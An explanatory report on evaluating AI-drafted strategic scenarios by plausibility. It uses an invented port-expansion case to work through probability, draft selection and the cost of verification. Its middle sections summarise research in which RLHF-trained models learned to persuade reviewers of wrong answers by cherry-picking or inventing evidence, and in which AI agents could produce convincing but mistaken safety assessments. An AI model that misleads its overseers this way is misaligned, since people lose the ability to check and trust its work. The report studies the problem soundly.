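# Judging AI-generated strategic scenarios when plausibility is the only available check

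## What a strategic scenario is and why its reader cannot check it

A strategic scenario is a narrative of how the present could develop into a particular future. It is usually one of a small set, which governments, companies and research groups use to think through decisions whose results lie years away. Herman Kahn, who wrote about possible wars at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, took a word from theatre and film and gave it its present use in the 1960s. The oil company Shell made the method known in the early 1970s. Its managers had worked through a story of disrupted supply before the 1973 embargo, as Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi recount in *Polyscene* (2026).

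Writing scenarios used to take a workshop of experts and months of staff time, but large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can now draft them in minutes. The principal, the person or body that commissions a scenario and will act on it, has to accept or reject the draft long before anyone knows how things turn out. Often the principal can only check whether the story sounds plausible, and it can sound plausible for reasons unrelated to what will happen.

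### Scenario, forecast and plan

In *Defining scenario* (2018), Spaniol and Rowland collected 77 published definitions and counted the words in them. "Future" came up 85 times, "possible" 26 times and "plausible" 19 times. "Probable" is not among the 26 most frequent terms, partly because most of the definitions come from one school of scenario planning, Intuitive Logics, which treats plausibility as a measure of rigour. Another school works with probable futures. Spaniol and Rowland's synthesis defines a scenario as a possible and plausible story about the future that concerns forces outside its users' control and belongs to a set of meaningfully different alternatives.

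Official definitions distinguish scenarios from forecasts, which give the chance that a defined event happens by a certain date, and from plans, which set out what an organisation will do. EFRAG's *Scenario*, a glossary entry for the European Union's corporate reporting standards, explicitly excludes predictions and forecasts. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures for AI and treats their likelihood as out of scope. It also leaves out any policy response by the UK government, so that departments can test their own policies against each future.

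Many practitioners would add that accuracy is not the purpose of a scenario. The discussion that goes into a scenario often matters as much as the document, according to the Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight*. This is a fair defence of a workshop, but a weaker defence of a text that a ministry had an AI generate and then used to decide on an investment.

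### The port example

Take an invented case. A transport ministry, deciding whether to expand its container port, asks an AI for a ten-year scenario. The draft has four steps:

- (a) insurance premiums on the main canal route double within two years;
- (b) two large shipping lines reroute for good by year four;
- (c) a rival port opens by year six;
- (d) the ministry's port loses half its traffic by year ten.

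Plausibility is a reader's judgment that the events described could happen, which is weaker than judging them likely. Precedent alone is almost enough to make step (b) plausible, since container lines began diverting ships from the Red Sea in December 2023. Planners also ask for other qualities, such as internal consistency, but plausibility is the minimum requirement, and it does not rank the scenarios that meet it. Abdelwahed and colleagues treat all the scenarios in a set as equally plausible.

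An official may find every step of the story more likely than not, even though the story as a whole is improbable. Suppose each of its four steps has a 0.7 chance of happening, given that the steps before it have happened. The chance that all four happen is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.24, so the story would fail about three times in four.

Persuasiveness is how much a text changes its readers' beliefs or choices, whether or not it is right. If the AI added a paragraph about idle cranes and a tense meeting of underwriters, the official might be more convinced, even though the case for higher premiums would be the same.

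Accuracy is how well a text's claims match the facts and its forecasts match what later happens. A reader can check some of these now, such as a claim about today's premium, but others only in year ten. A dull table that projects a 4% fall in traffic might turn out to be accurate even if it persuades nobody.

The ministry cannot really stay neutral about likelihood, even though the glossaries recommend it. Dropping the expansion makes sense only if the chance of step (d) is above some level, so an official who drops it has judged that the chance is above that level, whether or not they write down a number.

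### Why the outcome does not settle it

Forecasters can score their predictions with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A lower score is better. Suppose an analyst gives step (a) a probability of 0.7. If premiums double in time, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If they don't, it is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49.

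One such score means very little. Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur, matters more. About 70% of the events that a calibrated analyst rates at 0.7 should happen. Suppose a second analyst says 0.9 when the true chance is 0.7. This overconfident analyst has a 70% chance of getting the better score on any single question, 0.01 against 0.09. Over many questions, though, the calibrated analyst averages 0.21 and the overconfident one 0.25, the same as answering 0.5 every time. That gap takes around 80 independent questions of this kind to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out luck.

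The port scenario has four claims and no probabilities. The ministry has to choose now, but it may not know whether step (a) was right until year two, or step (d) until year ten. By the time the traffic figures come in, the officials who chose will probably have moved on.

The scenario may also change the decision it was about. Suppose the ministry believes the draft, shelves the expansion and cuts port fees to keep the shipping lines. If traffic stays up, either the scenario was wrong or it led the ministry to prevent the loss, and the traffic figures fit both explanations. If the lines leave because the port never expanded, the draft looks accurate even though acting on it caused them to leave. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) lists questions recommended to departments using the UK's AI scenarios, including whether a department's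 own proposal makes some scenarios more likely. To answer that properly, the ministry would need to know what would have happened if it had ignored the draft.

Scenarios come in sets, and there is only one history to compare each set with. The Government Office for Science expects the real future to include elements from each of its five scenarios, and a set built on that expectation is very hard to prove wrong. The *Polyscene* software, which generates scenarios by searching through permitted sequences of events, produced sets for four shipping routes with three outcomes each, such as the route closing, shipping lines diverting, or both. Its set for the Suez Canal, starting from January 2021, contained the blockage of that March and the later Red Sea diversion. But a set that covers most of the ways a route can fail will usually contain the way it did fail. Such broad coverage helps a company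 prepare, but the match is weak evidence for any single story in the set.

The ministry cannot settle the question by asking experts either, because they disagree. A marine insurer may expect the lines to come back as soon as premiums fall, while a shipping economist may expect them to stay away. Expert panels produce scenario sets without resolving such disputes. The Government Office for Science consulted more than 70 experts for its original 2023 AI scenarios. Five uncertainties with two extremes each gave 32 combinations, and removing the incoherent or implausible ones left 13. The experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, not for the futures they expected to come about.

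Some scenario planners go further and hold that judgments of probability are impossible under deep uncertainty. That may be close to true for the whole ten-year story, but it seems too strong for step (a), since marine insurers routinely price the risk of a voyage.

### How institutions draft scenarios with AI

People have been using AI to write strategic scenarios for only a few years. *AI-assisted scenario generation for strategic planning* (2023) found that ChatGPT could write numerous scenarios on almost any topic at essentially no cost, though their usefulness depended on how well the user prompted it. By mid-2025 the practice was common. The World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025), written jointly with the OECD, surveyed 167 foresight experts in 55 countries. Two-thirds used AI, and 63% of those users applied it to scenario development. Their main reservation was unreliable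 or shallow output. Some also complained that they couldn't see the tools' sources and reasoning, which made drafts laborious to check.

The OECD's *Instant Scenarios* describes a method developed by two of its staff who had "minutes, not weeks" before strategy meetings. They spent about half of their time mapping their own organisation, the bodies it deals with and the wider forces around it, and the rest on seven prompts. The user first gives the model the map, then asks it to list the organisation's objectives. In the third and fourth prompts, the user asks for changes among the partner bodies and in the wider world that "could plausibly disrupt or redirect" those objectives. The fifth prompt has the model combine the answers into four contrasting stories with catchy names, and the last two have it turn the stories into strategic questions and a summary table. Plausibility is a requirement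 from the third prompt on, but the user never asks for a probability or a source.

The two staff members call the product "fast-food foresight." They tell users to check for hallucinations (facts the model has made up). They consider the drafts adequate for informal talk among critical colleagues who know that scenarios are fiction, but warn that the text would not meet the standards for official publication without thorough review.

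Ramirez, Lang and colleagues, a team of two Oxford scenario specialists and two company managers, describe a slower process in *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, a manuscript for MIT Sloan Management Review. It starts from the "ghost scenario", the unspoken assumptions about the future behind a company's current strategy. Fazer, a Finnish food company, listed 15 such assumptions, worked through eight in a two-day workshop with 20 senior staff, and had half a dozen alternative futures within two months. At Unum, a British insurer, staff used language models to find data sources on 15 topics and then read the sources themselves. Workshop groups mapped chains of events that could plausibly lead to a given state of the world in 2040. A model then turned the finished scenarios into vivid narratives, and the team added three-minute AI-generated videos.

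Ramirez and colleagues estimate that AI halved the time needed to produce narratives and videos at Fazer and cut it by 40% at Unum. These are the participants' own estimates, and they concern only speed. Ramirez and colleagues write that evaluating the quality of the model's output "comes down to assessments of plausibility", in the context of relevance and usefulness, and they concede that users may lack the knowledge for this or bring biases to it. In one prompt, Fazer asked the model to make a description "more captivating". In the terms of the port example, Fazer was asking for a more persuasive description, but not a more accurate one. However, Fazer also asked the model for reasons why the future might not be plausible, and took the descriptions to outside experts.

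Faster drafting can reduce the attention each scenario gets. *Outsmarting uncertainty*, a summary from the Queensland University of Technology, describes a government pilot in which AI cut staff hours by 60 to 70% and doubled output from four scenarios to eight. If the saving covers the whole exercise, staff spent only 15 to 20% as much time on each scenario as before. Subject experts still validated the results, but they had twice as many to review.

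One response is to automate the checking as well, using an LLM judge, which is a language model that grades text, often text that another model wrote. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), a study of the risks of AI agents at work, used one because it had far more scenarios than people could read. Forty-five workers each rated 10 of the roughly 70 scenarios for their job, and a judge extended the ratings beyond that sample. An OpenAI model had written the scenarios, so the researchers chose Google's Gemini as judge, reasoning that models tend to favour their own output. When they compared two models' plausibility ratings, the exact scores rarely matched, but both fell in the same broad band (positive, neutral or negative) 98.9% of the time. This shows only that the models agreed on how plausible the scenarios seemed, and two models can miss the same problems as easily as two officials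 can.

After a freedom of information request, Thomas (2026) reported in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* that the British defence ministry leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information.

### What the reader can still check

A careful official can check much of the port draft. If it quotes today's insurance premium, a broker can confirm the figure. If it cites a study, the official can find out whether the study exists and supports the claim. The official can also find out whether the rival port in step (c) has a site, a permit and financing today.

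Simple arithmetic can expose gaps in a scenario. Suppose the two shipping lines that leave in step (b) carry 30% of the port's containers. In step (d) the port loses half its containers, so another 20 percentage points must come from the remaining 70. The rival port would therefore have to take more than a quarter of the other lines' business within four years of opening. If the draft doesn't explain how, the official can identify that gap without knowing anything about the future.

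Suppose the official checks the draft and finds that the premium is right, the studies are real, the rival port has its permit and the numbers add up. The decision still depends on four claims that no source can confirm today: that premiums will double, that a doubled premium is enough to make a shipping line leave, that the line will stay away once the premium falls again, and that other customers will follow it. AI safety researchers call work like this a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, meaning one that lacks clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. The official can ask for the reasoning behind each claim, but would again have to judge that reasoning largely by how plausible it sounds.

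## Why a convincing scenario can be wrong

### Detail lowers the odds

If each of the four steps in the port story has a 0.7 chance, given the steps before it, the whole story has a chance of about 0.24. If a marine economist instead puts those chances at 0.7, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5, the running product falls from 0.7 to 0.42, then to 0.29, and the whole story has a chance of about 0.15.

Meanwhile the story gets easier to believe. If the draft jumped from the rerouted lines straight to the loss of half the traffic, an official would ask where the rest of the cargo went. The rival port in step (c) explains where it went. But a version that leaves out the rival port allows traffic to collapse with or without one, so it can't be less probable than the full story. If the chance of (d) without a rival port is 0.1, the shorter version has a probability of 0.42 × (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1), or about 0.16,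 which is slightly higher than the full story's, though it reads worse. Experiments on the conjunction fallacy suggest that many readers would judge the full story more probable.

Small misjudgments also compound. An official who rates each step 0.1 too high gets 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.27, nearly double the economist's figure.

Multiplying the probabilities of a scenario's steps is easy to get wrong, because each probability must be conditional on the steps before it. A rival port might have only a 0.3 chance of opening in general, but a 0.7 chance once two large shipping lines are looking for a new port. Someone who multiplies by 0.3 gets 0.06 for the whole scenario, which is far too low. A step that follows almost automatically from the earlier ones barely lowers the scenario's probability.

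The ministry also cares about step (d) whatever causes it, and a recession or a new rail link could take half the port's traffic too. If the chance of that loss is 0.05 when steps (a) to (c) don't all happen, the total chance is 0.15 + 0.71 × 0.05, or about 0.18. So a low probability for one detailed story doesn't show that the port is safe.

### Picking the draft that reads best

An AI can write ten drafts almost as cheaply as one, and the obvious thing to do is keep the best. Let A be how good a draft looks and R how good it really is, both in standard deviations from the average draft and jointly normal, with a correlation of ρ. Then R equals ρ × A plus a remainder that has nothing to do with A. Choosing the draft with the highest A leaves the remainder at its average of zero, which gives

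expected real quality of the chosen draft = ρ × (expected maximum of n draws).

The expected maximum of ten draws from a standard normal distribution is about 1.54. If the correlation between plausibility ratings and actual quality is ρ = 0.3, the highest-rated of ten drafts therefore looks 1.54 standard deviations better than average but is really only about 0.46 better. Roughly one time in three, it is worse than the average draft. Going from ten drafts to a hundred raises the apparent advantage to 2.51 and the real one to only 0.75, so the extra drafts mostly increase confidence in the chosen draft rather than its quality. The value of 0.3 is illustrative, and a principal would need outcomes to compare with the ratings to find the true one.

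Animal breeders have long used a version of this formula to predict how much of the parents' advantage will show up in the offspring. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested a more elaborate version on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model proposed four rewrites, and the system kept the best scorer if it beat the current version on a small set of questions. They also scored the versions on 600 questions not used in the selection. With 16 questions in the small set, the rewrites accepted in the first round overstated their true gain by an average of 9.1 percentage points, against a predicted 9.0. With 256 questions, the overstatement was 0.1 points, against a predicted 1.3. The formula worked better on average than for individual tasks and models, where its predictions were off by several points.

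Those models were answering questions with known answers, and a bigger question set nearly removed the problem. The ministry can't apply the same fix to year ten, because it has no questions about that year with known answers.

Overrating the chosen draft is a different mistake from choosing the wrong one, a distinction that *Valuing Winners* (2026) draws for randomised experiments. If all ten port drafts are equally weak, the official will overrate the winner but lose nothing by picking it. If one of the ten is excellent but dull, the official may pass it over and lose a good deal. Lowering the estimate of the winner's quality corrects the official's confidence in both cases, but it doesn't help the official identify the better draft.

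### When picking makes things worse

As long as ρ is positive and the normal assumption holds, choosing by appearance beats choosing at random, though it helps less than it seems to. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the same result for a score that equals true quality plus independent noise. If well-behaved noise is the only source of error, true quality must keep rising as the score rises. In the paper's experiments, true quality rose and then fell as the optimisation went on, so simple noise was not the only source of error.

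One possible factor is how the errors are distributed. Very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution but occur now and then under a heavy-tailed one, and a search for the highest score tends to find them. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that with normal errors the link between measure and goal weakens very slowly as the measure is pushed up, whereas with heavy-tailed errors it can turn negative. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that the errors are independent of the goal. It finds that the dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when both have light tails, but it also constructs a heavy-tailed case in which pushing the measure too far does harm. For the ministry, a heavy-tailed error would be an occasional draft so gripping that its appeal has almost no connection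 with its content. Ten drafts may include none like this, but a thousand probably include one, and it would score highest.

Sparse evidence can also make an option look better than it is. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) analyzes a simple case in which a model predicts well on average but poorly where data are sparse. Searching for the best option leads to the sparse region, where the model predicts a large gain but the real gain is zero. Scenario writers deliberately work where data are sparse, because they ask about futures with few precedents.

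The correlation between a scenario's appeal and its quality can also become negative. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues analysed 2.1 million preprints along with peer review reports, and found that the use of language models had reversed the relationship between complex writing and the quality of a paper. A reader who still took complex prose as a good sign would now tend to choose weaker papers. The same reversal can happen with scenarios, because adding steps makes a story more coherent but less probable. If the correlation were −0.2, the most appealing of ten drafts would be about 0.31 standard deviations worse than average.

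Revision can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the official repeatedly asks for a new version and keeps whichever reads better, much as Fazer asked its model to make a description more captivating. If the revisions differ only in features that please the reader, and the typical revision drops a qualification or adds a speculative link, the draft gets worse while each round seems to improve it. Hu and Tang derive this result for candidates that are equally harmful. Keeping whichever scores better lowers true performance over time, even though every accepted change raises the score, and having more candidates per round speeds up the decline.

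The conditions for a sustained decline are plausible. In Hu and Tang's runs, only 4 to 39% of rewrites after the first were real improvements. But the decline appeared only in their exploratory runs, not in the pre-registered ones, so it is better to treat it as a risk than as the normal outcome.

### Errors that reviewers are bad at catching

So far, this report has treated the reader's impression as a noisy measure of quality, but a measure can also be wrong in a consistent direction. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute consider this problem in a plan to have AI agents do the research needed to make more powerful AI safe. They argue that the agents could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments even if none of them is trying to deceive anyone.

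Bowkis and colleagues focus on hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, and judging the port scenario involves this kind of work. Fuzzy tasks lack the clear criteria of crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people reliably spot a bus in a photograph, even though nobody can fully define what one looks like. As an example of human judgment going wrong, Bowkis and colleagues cite nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted an invisible medium for light waves without good evidence for it.

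#### Optimisation pressure

Developers train language models partly on human approval. If reviewers catch some kinds of error and miss others, training removes the kinds they catch and leaves mostly the kinds they miss.

Training a model to win human approval can make its answers more convincing without making them more correct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models on rewards that imitated human judgment, then gave people three minutes to check an answer about a long text or ten minutes to check a program. After training, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the task and the reward, while correctness barely changed. In one of the reading tests, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65%. The models had learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence and to argue consistently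 for false conclusions, although nobody had set out to teach them this.

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measured whether a model's explanation helps a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. Their raters were mostly other language models, whose verdicts they compared with those of 19 students. In one model family, raters who read the explanations caught 72% of the wrong arithmetic answers that had fooled them without explanations. That fell to 60% after the model was trained on preferences. Across seven models, the more accurate ones tended to do worse on this measure. Rewriting the explanations in a clearer or more formal style did not consistently help, so an official who asks the AI for a clearer draft may not find its mistakes any easier to spot. Having a stronger model check each claim and mark the doubtful ones did help on factual questions.

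A model's errors can become harder to spot even when it isn't rewarded for pleasing people. Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, trained an image-description model purely on correctness. Its accuracy on their test rose from 61% to 77%, but the share of its false statements that people noticed fell from 70% to 60%. When the training penalized hard-to-spot errors more heavily, people noticed 77% of false statements and accuracy rose slightly further.

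A better model can still leave the reader with fewer hidden errors overall, even as each one gets harder to find. Multiplying the error rates by the share of errors that people missed gives about 12 unnoticed errors per hundred answers before the correctness-only training and about 9 after it. This is only a rough estimate because the two rates come from different tasks.

#### Unfamiliar mistakes

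Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to make mistakes that reviewers overlook because people would not make them. For instance, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. An experienced official who knows how consultants tend to go wrong, perhaps by extending last year's trend or flattering the client's plan, may not think to check whether an AI-generated draft treats the insurance premium as a charge per voyage on page two and per year on page six.

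This part of the argument probably applies to strategy too, but it has the least support. Models learn from human writing, so many of their mistakes are likely to be ordinary human ones.

#### Correlated errors

If ten studies indicate that a system is safe but all depend on the same doubtful assumption, anyone who counts them as independent evidence will be far too confident. Bowkis and colleagues argue that research by AI agents is especially prone to this problem because the agents share weights, training data and training methods. They add that forecasters face the same problem whenever they combine judgments.

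Strategic scenarios drafted by the same model can share the same errors. Ten drafts of a port scenario, for example, may all assume that the canal stays dangerous. If the errors in any two drafts' probabilities have a correlation of 0.8, averaging all ten gives about as much information as 1.2 independent drafts, since 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.8) ≈ 1.2. Choosing among the drafts can't expose an assumption that they all make. Asking a different company's model may help, but only to the extent that its errors differ. Human experts share assumptions too, and a ministry that always consults the same circle has a milder version of the problem.

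#### What is different about strategy

Bowkis and colleagues accept that scientists usually correct their errors by trying again. They worry that in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue intended goals, a mistaken assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone notices the mistake. A port ministry has a better chance of correcting a mistake, because it will know about premiums by year two and may be able to build the expansion in phases. Still, a country seldom expands its main port, so an official gets very little practice at judging ten-year scenarios against results.

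Another of their concerns, that AI may come to rely on arguments no human can follow, matters little here for now, because an official can follow everything the port draft says about ships, fees and insurance. The volume of output is a more realistic concern, because the Queensland pilot doubled the number of scenarios its experts had to review.

### What checking costs

Even a reader who could judge a scenario might not find it worth the expense. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model an economy in which AI makes work cheap to produce while people remain slow at verifying it. In their model the cost of verifying a task is

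expert's wage × feedback delay / expert's experience.

The feedback delay is the time until the result is known, which is milliseconds for a coding error and years for an investment in a start-up. For the same expert at the same wage, step (d) of the port scenario costs five times as much to verify as step (a), because its result takes ten years instead of two. Experience lowers the cost by letting experts foresee results, but if their pay rises faster than their experience, the best experts become the most expensive way to check.

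Catalini and colleagues' model predicts that people will use AI output unverified when it costs less than human work and verifying it costs more than they are willing to spend. They put corporate strategy and macroeconomic policy in this category and call such work "dangerously easy to fake". An AI can do well on what people can see now, such as persuasive rhetoric, while any failure stays hidden for years. They call output that passes every available test but fails its purpose "counterfeit utility". Using a second AI as the checker makes verification look cheap, but both may miss the same errors.

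Catalini and colleagues assume this formula rather than estimating it from data. It also seems to overstate how hard the checking itself is. A broker can confirm today's premium in an afternoon, however many years the scenario covers. The formula includes the delay because, in their account, an expert who approves long-range advice risks being held responsible for the outcome. That describes an insurer or an investment partner better than a civil servant who will have changed jobs by year ten. But the civil servant's position makes the problem worse in another way, because someone who won't be answerable for the result has little reason to pay for a thorough check.

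Evidence from the job market supports the claim that AI makes signals of quality easier to fake. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied Freelancer.com after the site gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. The letters became better tailored to the job posts, but the correlation between tailoring and callbacks from employers fell by 52%, and employers relied more on work histories. The ministry could likewise give less weight to the prose and ask for the adviser's track record, but no current AI model has existed long enough to have a track record on ten-year scenarios.

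### The case for trusting a plausible draft

Plausibility carries some information. By the formula for choosing drafts, any positive correlation between plausibility and soundness beats picking at random. How much information it carries depends on how often unsound drafts also seem plausible. Suppose 30% of drafts are sound and an official accepts 90% of the sound ones. If the official also accepts 41% of the unsound ones, the rate at which Wen and colleagues' readers accepted wrong answers before training, then an accepted draft has a 48% chance of being sound. At the 65% they found after training, the chance is 37%, not far above the initial 30%. Rejection is more informative. In both cases, a draft that the official finds implausible has less than a 12% chance of being sound. Judging plausibility is therefore a reasonable way to reject drafts but a poor way to choose among the rest.

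Defenders of AI drafts can also point out that human advisers get hired for sounding right. Consultants win contracts with presentations, and few clients check ten years later who was correct. This is a good argument against simply replacing the AI with a consultancy, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human research also contains undetected errors. The differences are mostly of degree. A ministry might compare three consultants' proposals but a hundred AI drafts, and one widely used model can repeat the same error for many clients at once. A consultant also has a reputation to lose. Only a direct comparison can show whether those differences outweigh the AI's wider reading and lower price.

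A scenario can be useful for many purposes without being likely, as scenario planners would probably point out. An 18% chance of losing half the port's traffic is worth preparing for, and the draft might prompt the ministry to build in phases or sign longer contracts with the shipping lines. But if the ministry uses the same draft to decide whether to build at all, it needs to know how likely the loss is. Suppose the expansion gains 200 million euros if traffic holds and loses 600 million if half of it disappears. The expansion breaks even when the chance of the loss is 25%. At 18% the ministry should build, with an expected gain of 56 million, but an official persuaded by the story that the loss is as likely as not would cancel the project.

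## How scenario planners define and rate plausibility

### Why planners avoid probabilities

Many scenario planners would refuse to put an 18% chance, or any other probability, on the port losing half its traffic. They write scenarios to widen what decision-makers pay attention to, and they find probabilities too constraining for that because people derive them from past events. Ramírez, Churchhouse and colleagues, in *Using Scenario Planning to Reshape Strategy*, advise organisations to get better at coping with uncertainty instead of trying to predict the future. Bradfield (2012), in *Scenario success criteria*, reduced the many definitions of scenario planning to a few aims: understanding the causes behind events, challenging conventional thinking and improving decisions.

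Assigning probabilities also requires a complete list of rival outcomes, because the probabilities have to add up to one. Shell avoided probabilities in its scenario work of the 1970s and 1980s for this reason. Suppose the ministry lists three futures for its port and gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If an official then thinks of a fourth, such as a drought that closes the canal, at least one of the other figures has to fall, even though nobody has learned anything new about those futures. Derbyshire, in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, avoids this problem by drawing on the economist G. L. S. Shackle, who asked how surprised a person would be if something happened. Any number of futures can be unsurprising at the same time, so adding a fourth does not change the ratings of the first three.

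This is a good argument against dividing 100% among a handful of stories. It is weaker against estimating a probability for step (d) alone, because the port will either have lost half its traffic by year ten or not, and those two outcomes cover every possibility. An official can raise the estimate a little to allow for causes nobody has thought of. A ministry can use both plausibility and probability, though planners have often treated them as belonging to rival schools. It can use plausibility to choose which futures to write about, and estimate probabilities only for the few events on which its decision depends.

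### Five criteria

Planners' checklists differ, but five criteria recur. Each scenario should be plausible, internally consistent, relevant to the decision and challenging to the decision-makers, and the scenarios in a set should differ from one another.

Plausibility is the hardest of these to define. Urueña (2019), in *Understanding "plausibility"*, finds no consensus among planners on its meaning. Wiek, Keeler and colleagues (2013), in *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, consider a scenario plausible enough if it holds enough evidence to count as "occurrable". They developed a set of indications for judging this and illustrated them with scenarios for Phoenix, Arizona. In the port draft, the Red Sea diversions would be such evidence for step (b), and a site and a permit would be evidence for step (c).

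Step (d) is harder to judge because an official who knows today's port well has no experience of the port in the scenario. The official has to imagine a world in which premiums have doubled, two lines have gone and a rival port is open, and then decide what could happen there. Nordmann, in *(Im)Plausibility2*, calls this "plausibility squared", a judgment about what is plausible inside an imagined world that is itself only more or less plausible.

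The other criteria are easier to apply. The draft would be inconsistent if premiums fell back in year three and the lines then rerouted for good in year four to save money, unless it gave some other reason for them to stay away. It is relevant because losing half the traffic would change the case for expansion. It would challenge a ministry that expects traffic to grow with trade, but not one that has worried about the canal for years. No single draft can meet the last criterion, which requires the scenarios to differ from one another. If the AI's other three stories have the port losing 40%, 60% and 70% of its traffic, all four are versions of the same scenario. A proper set might include a future in which the lines come back and another in which the rival port opens but fails.

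Two of the criteria pull against each other, since a story that challenges officials' expectations is likely to strike them as less plausible.

### Checking whether the assumptions support each other

There are more formal methods for checking internal consistency than for any other criterion. Kosow (2015), in *New outlooks in traceability and consistency of integrated scenarios*, treats consistency as a substitute for empirical validation, which is impossible for a future that hasn't arrived. In consistency analysis, a common method, planners ask whether two developments can coexist. Weimer-Jehle's cross-impact balance is stricter because it also considers which development influences which.

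The planner lists the uncertain factors and a few possible states for each. Experts then score how strongly each state of one factor favours or hinders each state of another, commonly from −3 to +3. To test a combination of states, one for each factor, the planner adds up the scores that every possible state receives from the chosen states of the other factors. The combination is consistent if each chosen state's total is at least as high as that of any alternative state of the same factor.

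Here is an invented matrix for the port, with two states per factor. A positive score favours the state at the head of the column, and a negative score favours its opposite.

| If this is the case | Lines avoid the canal | Rival port opens |
|---|---|---|
| Premiums are high | +3 | 0 |
| Premiums are normal | −1 | 0 |
| Lines avoid the canal | – | +2 |
| Lines use the canal | – | −2 |
| Rival port opens | +2 | – |
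| No rival port | −2 | – |

Nothing in the matrix influences premiums, so either level fits. In the draft's combination, premiums are high, the lines avoid the canal and the rival port opens. This combination is consistent because the lines' total is 3 + 2 = +5, which favours avoiding the canal, and the rival port's total is +2, which favours opening. If the rival port doesn't open, the lines still avoid the canal, at 3 − 2 = +1, but their absence favours a rival port by +2, so the combination fails. Consistency analysis would probably have passed that combination, since lines can avoid a canal without a new port opening.

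Of the eight possible combinations, three are consistent. One is the draft's, and another has normal premiums, lines on the canal and no rival port. In the third, premiums are normal but the lines stay away because the rival port is open (−1 + 2 = +1). This third combination is useful because the draft assumed the lines would stay away after premiums fell, and the matrix gives a reason why they might.

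It depends on a single score, though. A shipping economist might enter −1 for the effect of normal premiums, while a marine insurer who expects the lines to return as soon as premiums fall might enter −3. With the insurer's score, the total is −3 + 2 = −1, and the third combination disappears. The method shows the ministry exactly where its experts disagree, which a smooth narrative doesn't, but it can't show which of them is right. The totals also aren't probabilities, so a combination with a total of +5 isn't five times as likely as one with +1.

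Such a check can find gaps that even careful scenario writers leave. Kosow reports that Schweizer and Kriegler reconstructed the storylines behind a set of emissions scenarios from the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel. The storylines varied widely in internal consistency, and the set lacked several fully consistent scenarios.

A consistency test can also reject too many combinations. The draft's year two combines high premiums, lines still on the canal and no rival port, which is inconsistent but describes the period just before the lines leave. Some researchers who study large social transitions criticise the consistency requirement because inconsistencies are often a sign that a system is about to change.

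### What the rating instruments measure

*The value of mass-produced COVID-19 scenarios* (Crawford and Wright, 2022) reviewed the quality of 213 hurriedly written scenarios from the first wave of the pandemic, collected from 43 publications. It profiled each one on 11 points. Four covered the process: who wrote the scenario, whether decision-makers took part, how the writers gathered information, and whether they returned to the scenario later. The other seven covered the content, including how many scenarios were in the set, how complex they were, and whether they had implications for action. Two raters who didn't know the researchers' hypotheses coded every scenario separately, then met until they agreed on every point.

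Most of the scenarios did poorly on process. Outsiders to the organisations concerned wrote 77% of them, and decision-makers took part in only five publications. One of the five was a set of three scenarios for container shipping, which the consultancy Drewry wrote after consulting Chinese port operators. About 83% of the scenarios were simple, often a paragraph or some bullet points, and 85% described a single moment instead of a chain of events. Publications most often contained three scenarios, usually a best case, a worst case and something in between. Only 16 publications drew any implications for action. Five organisations revisited their work, among them PwC, which updated its economic data in June 2020 but repeated its two scenarios word for word.

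Crawford and Wright used plausibility to decide what counted as a scenario, but it isn't one of the 11 points. Their standard was low. A publication passed if it referred to known facts, such as a real industry, and stated causal links that a reader could follow. The port draft would pass easily. The 11 points also don't cover whether later events matched a scenario, and Crawford and Wright say they could not assess how the scenarios affected their audiences.

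One criterion scenario planners use may work against accuracy. They count complexity as a sign of quality, since a single paragraph gives decision-makers little to discuss. That is reasonable for a workshop, but a ministry that scored its drafts this way could end up with a richer scenario that is less likely to happen.

Coherence is a poor guide for a different reason: writers achieve it easily. In *Scenario generation and scenario quality using the cone of plausibility*, Dhami, Wicke and Önkal (2022) trained people in a technique that intelligence analysts use, then had them write scenarios for the six months after a Turkish ban on Syrian refugees entering the country. The scenarios were significantly more likely to be of high quality on coherence than on completeness, relevance, plausibility or transparency.

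Curnin, Brooks and Brooks (2025), in *The Scenario Quality Assessment Method*, built an instrument for crisis management. They took criteria from the foresight literature, including creativity alongside critical thinking, then had scholars and practitioners try it to see how closely raters agreed. Creativity can conflict with plausibility. The Red Sea diversions, for example, make the port draft more plausible but less original.

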